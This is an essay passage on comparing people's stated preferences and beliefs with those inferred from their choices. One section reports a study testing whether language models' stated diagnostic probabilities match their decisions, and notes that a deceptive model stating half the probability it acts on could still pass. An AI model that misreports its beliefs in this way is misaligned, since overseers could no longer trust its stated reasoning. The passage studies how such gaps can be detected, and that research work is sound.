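The average correlation between stated and inferred weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a study of films. Decision scientists had predicted only 0.44 for homes. Some of this agreement was easy to achieve, because about half of the participants in the studies of homes relied on a single attribute and only had to name it. Without participants who relied on a single attribute, the correlations were 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

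Participants were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% identified the right method, compared with 17% expected from guessing. Only 40% had weighed the attributes as the classical model of rational choice assumes. The others took shortcuts, such as counting how many attributes favoured each home. An observer who applied the classical model to everyone would have misjudged many of them.

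People seem to know something about their preferences that isn't obvious from their choices. Morris and colleagues tested whether people report their weights accurately only because they remember their choices and work backwards, as an algorithm does. If so, their reports would add little to the inference. The researchers showed each participant's choices to another person and paid that person to work out the weights. These observers' average correlations were lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, even though the participants had received no bonus for accuracy.

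The conditions made self-knowledge easier, since a table listed the attributes and participants knew to pay attention to how they chose. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* (2024) found weaker agreement when parents chose between schools. In a sample of about 200 parents, the weights they stated would have led to a different choice in 16.4% of 2,828 decisions. The inferred weights had an average correlation of only 0.39 with another measure of how much each attribute mattered. This correlation is across parents for each attribute, while Morris and colleagues' is across attributes for each person, so the two aren't directly comparable.

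### Test stated beliefs against decisions

Those studies compare preferences, but Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) developed a test for beliefs and applied it to language models in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They asked a model for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, asked it to diagnose the patient or decline to. They then tested whether someone who held the stated beliefs could have made the same decisions.

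The test doesn't require knowing what the model wants. It assumes that the probabilities q of taking each action maximise:

Σ qₐ · EU(a) − C(q)

EU(a) is the expected utility of action a under the stated belief, and C can be any strictly convex function, which allows for randomness in the choices. Softmax choice is one special case. Two conditions follow:

- **Independence:** once we know the stated probability, the action gives no further information about whether the patient has the condition.
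- **Monotonicity:** as the stated probability rises, the choices shift towards actions that are relatively better if the patient has the condition. Formally, it must be possible to give each action a number dₐ, not all the same, so that Σ qₐ · dₐ never falls as the probability rises.

Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, and 30 of them have it. If the model diagnoses the disease in 15 of those 30 but in only 14 of the other 70, its decisions contain information that the stated probability doesn't.

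Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four tasks, which covered heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. Each task had 200 cases and five repetitions. If a model's stated probability were complete, also knowing its decision wouldn't help to predict who had the condition. This independence failed in all 16 combinations of model and task, though often by a small amount. Knowing the decision reduced the prediction error by an average of 4.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 5.1% for DeepSeek-R1, 6.2% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 15.2% for Llama. Choices clearly satisfied strict monotonicity in nine combinations, were consistent with the weak version in six, and clearly violated even the weak version in one.

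Passing both conditions wouldn't prove that a model is honest. A model that always stated half the probability it acted on could still pass, because the stated number would contain the same information and rise and fall with the real one. Yamin and colleagues accept that a sophisticated agent could pass the test while being deceptive.

Much of this also applies to people. A researcher could ask doctors how likely each patient is to be ill, record their decisions and later find out which patients were ill, without assuming how the doctors value each outcome. Independence should hold even for people who distort probabilities as prospect theory describes.

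Repeating the question is harder with people than with language models. A language model can start a new conversation with no memory of the last one, but a doctor who has just said "30%" may choose a treatment to match. Researchers could ask some doctors for probabilities and others for decisions, but the two groups may have different beliefs. The test also assumes that utility depends only on the action and the outcome, so a doctor who treats children more cautiously than adults could violate independence while reporting her beliefs honestly. However, researchers can pay people for accurate probabilities, and it is difficult to give a language model a credible incentive.

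### When the person and the inference disagree

Suppose Maya says she thought A was probably closed, but the model infers that she was confident it was open. The comparison with paid observers suggests that she has evidence nobody else has, which is one reason to believe her. The inference also depends on assumptions about how she plans, and if those assumptions are wrong, more data won't correct them.

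There are also good reasons to trust the inference. People may hide what influenced them, particularly in choices that affect others, and some don't know what did. In the studies by Morris and colleagues, people's accuracy about what influenced them ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and those who rated themselves as more insightful were not reliably more accurate. Behaviour is also much easier to collect on a large scale. According to *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023), real-world travel patterns often give the most natural view of travellers' preferences.

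The observer should first check whether Maya's stated belief really conflicts with her behaviour, by putting that belief into the model and refitting her desires. If this version predicts held-out choices about as well as the original, her behaviour gives no reason to reject what she says.

If it predicts much worse, the observer can look for a new choice about which the two accounts make different predictions. For example, if the smoker says she wants to quit but the model infers that she wants to smoke, the observer could offer her a free box that locks her cigarettes away until morning. She may take it if she expects to give in to temptation, but she has no use for it if she simply wants to smoke. If she refuses, the result is less clear, because she may want to quit but overestimate her willpower.

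The observer can also treat what a person says as evidence. Suppose Maya's choices leave it equally likely that she was confident or doubtful. If doubtful people say "I thought it was probably closed" 80% of the time and confident people say it 10% of the time, and Maya says it too, the probability that she was doubtful rises from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or 89%. If the rates were 50% and 40%, it would rise only to 56%. Studies of self-knowledge can help estimate these rates, but people who accurately report how they choose rental homes may be much less accurate about smoking.

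If what the smoker does still conflicts with what she says, which one to rely on depends on what the answer is for. A shop deciding how many cigarettes to stock should rely on what smokers do. An AI deciding whether to buy cigarettes for this smoker has more reason to rely on what she says, especially if she still says it when she is craving one.
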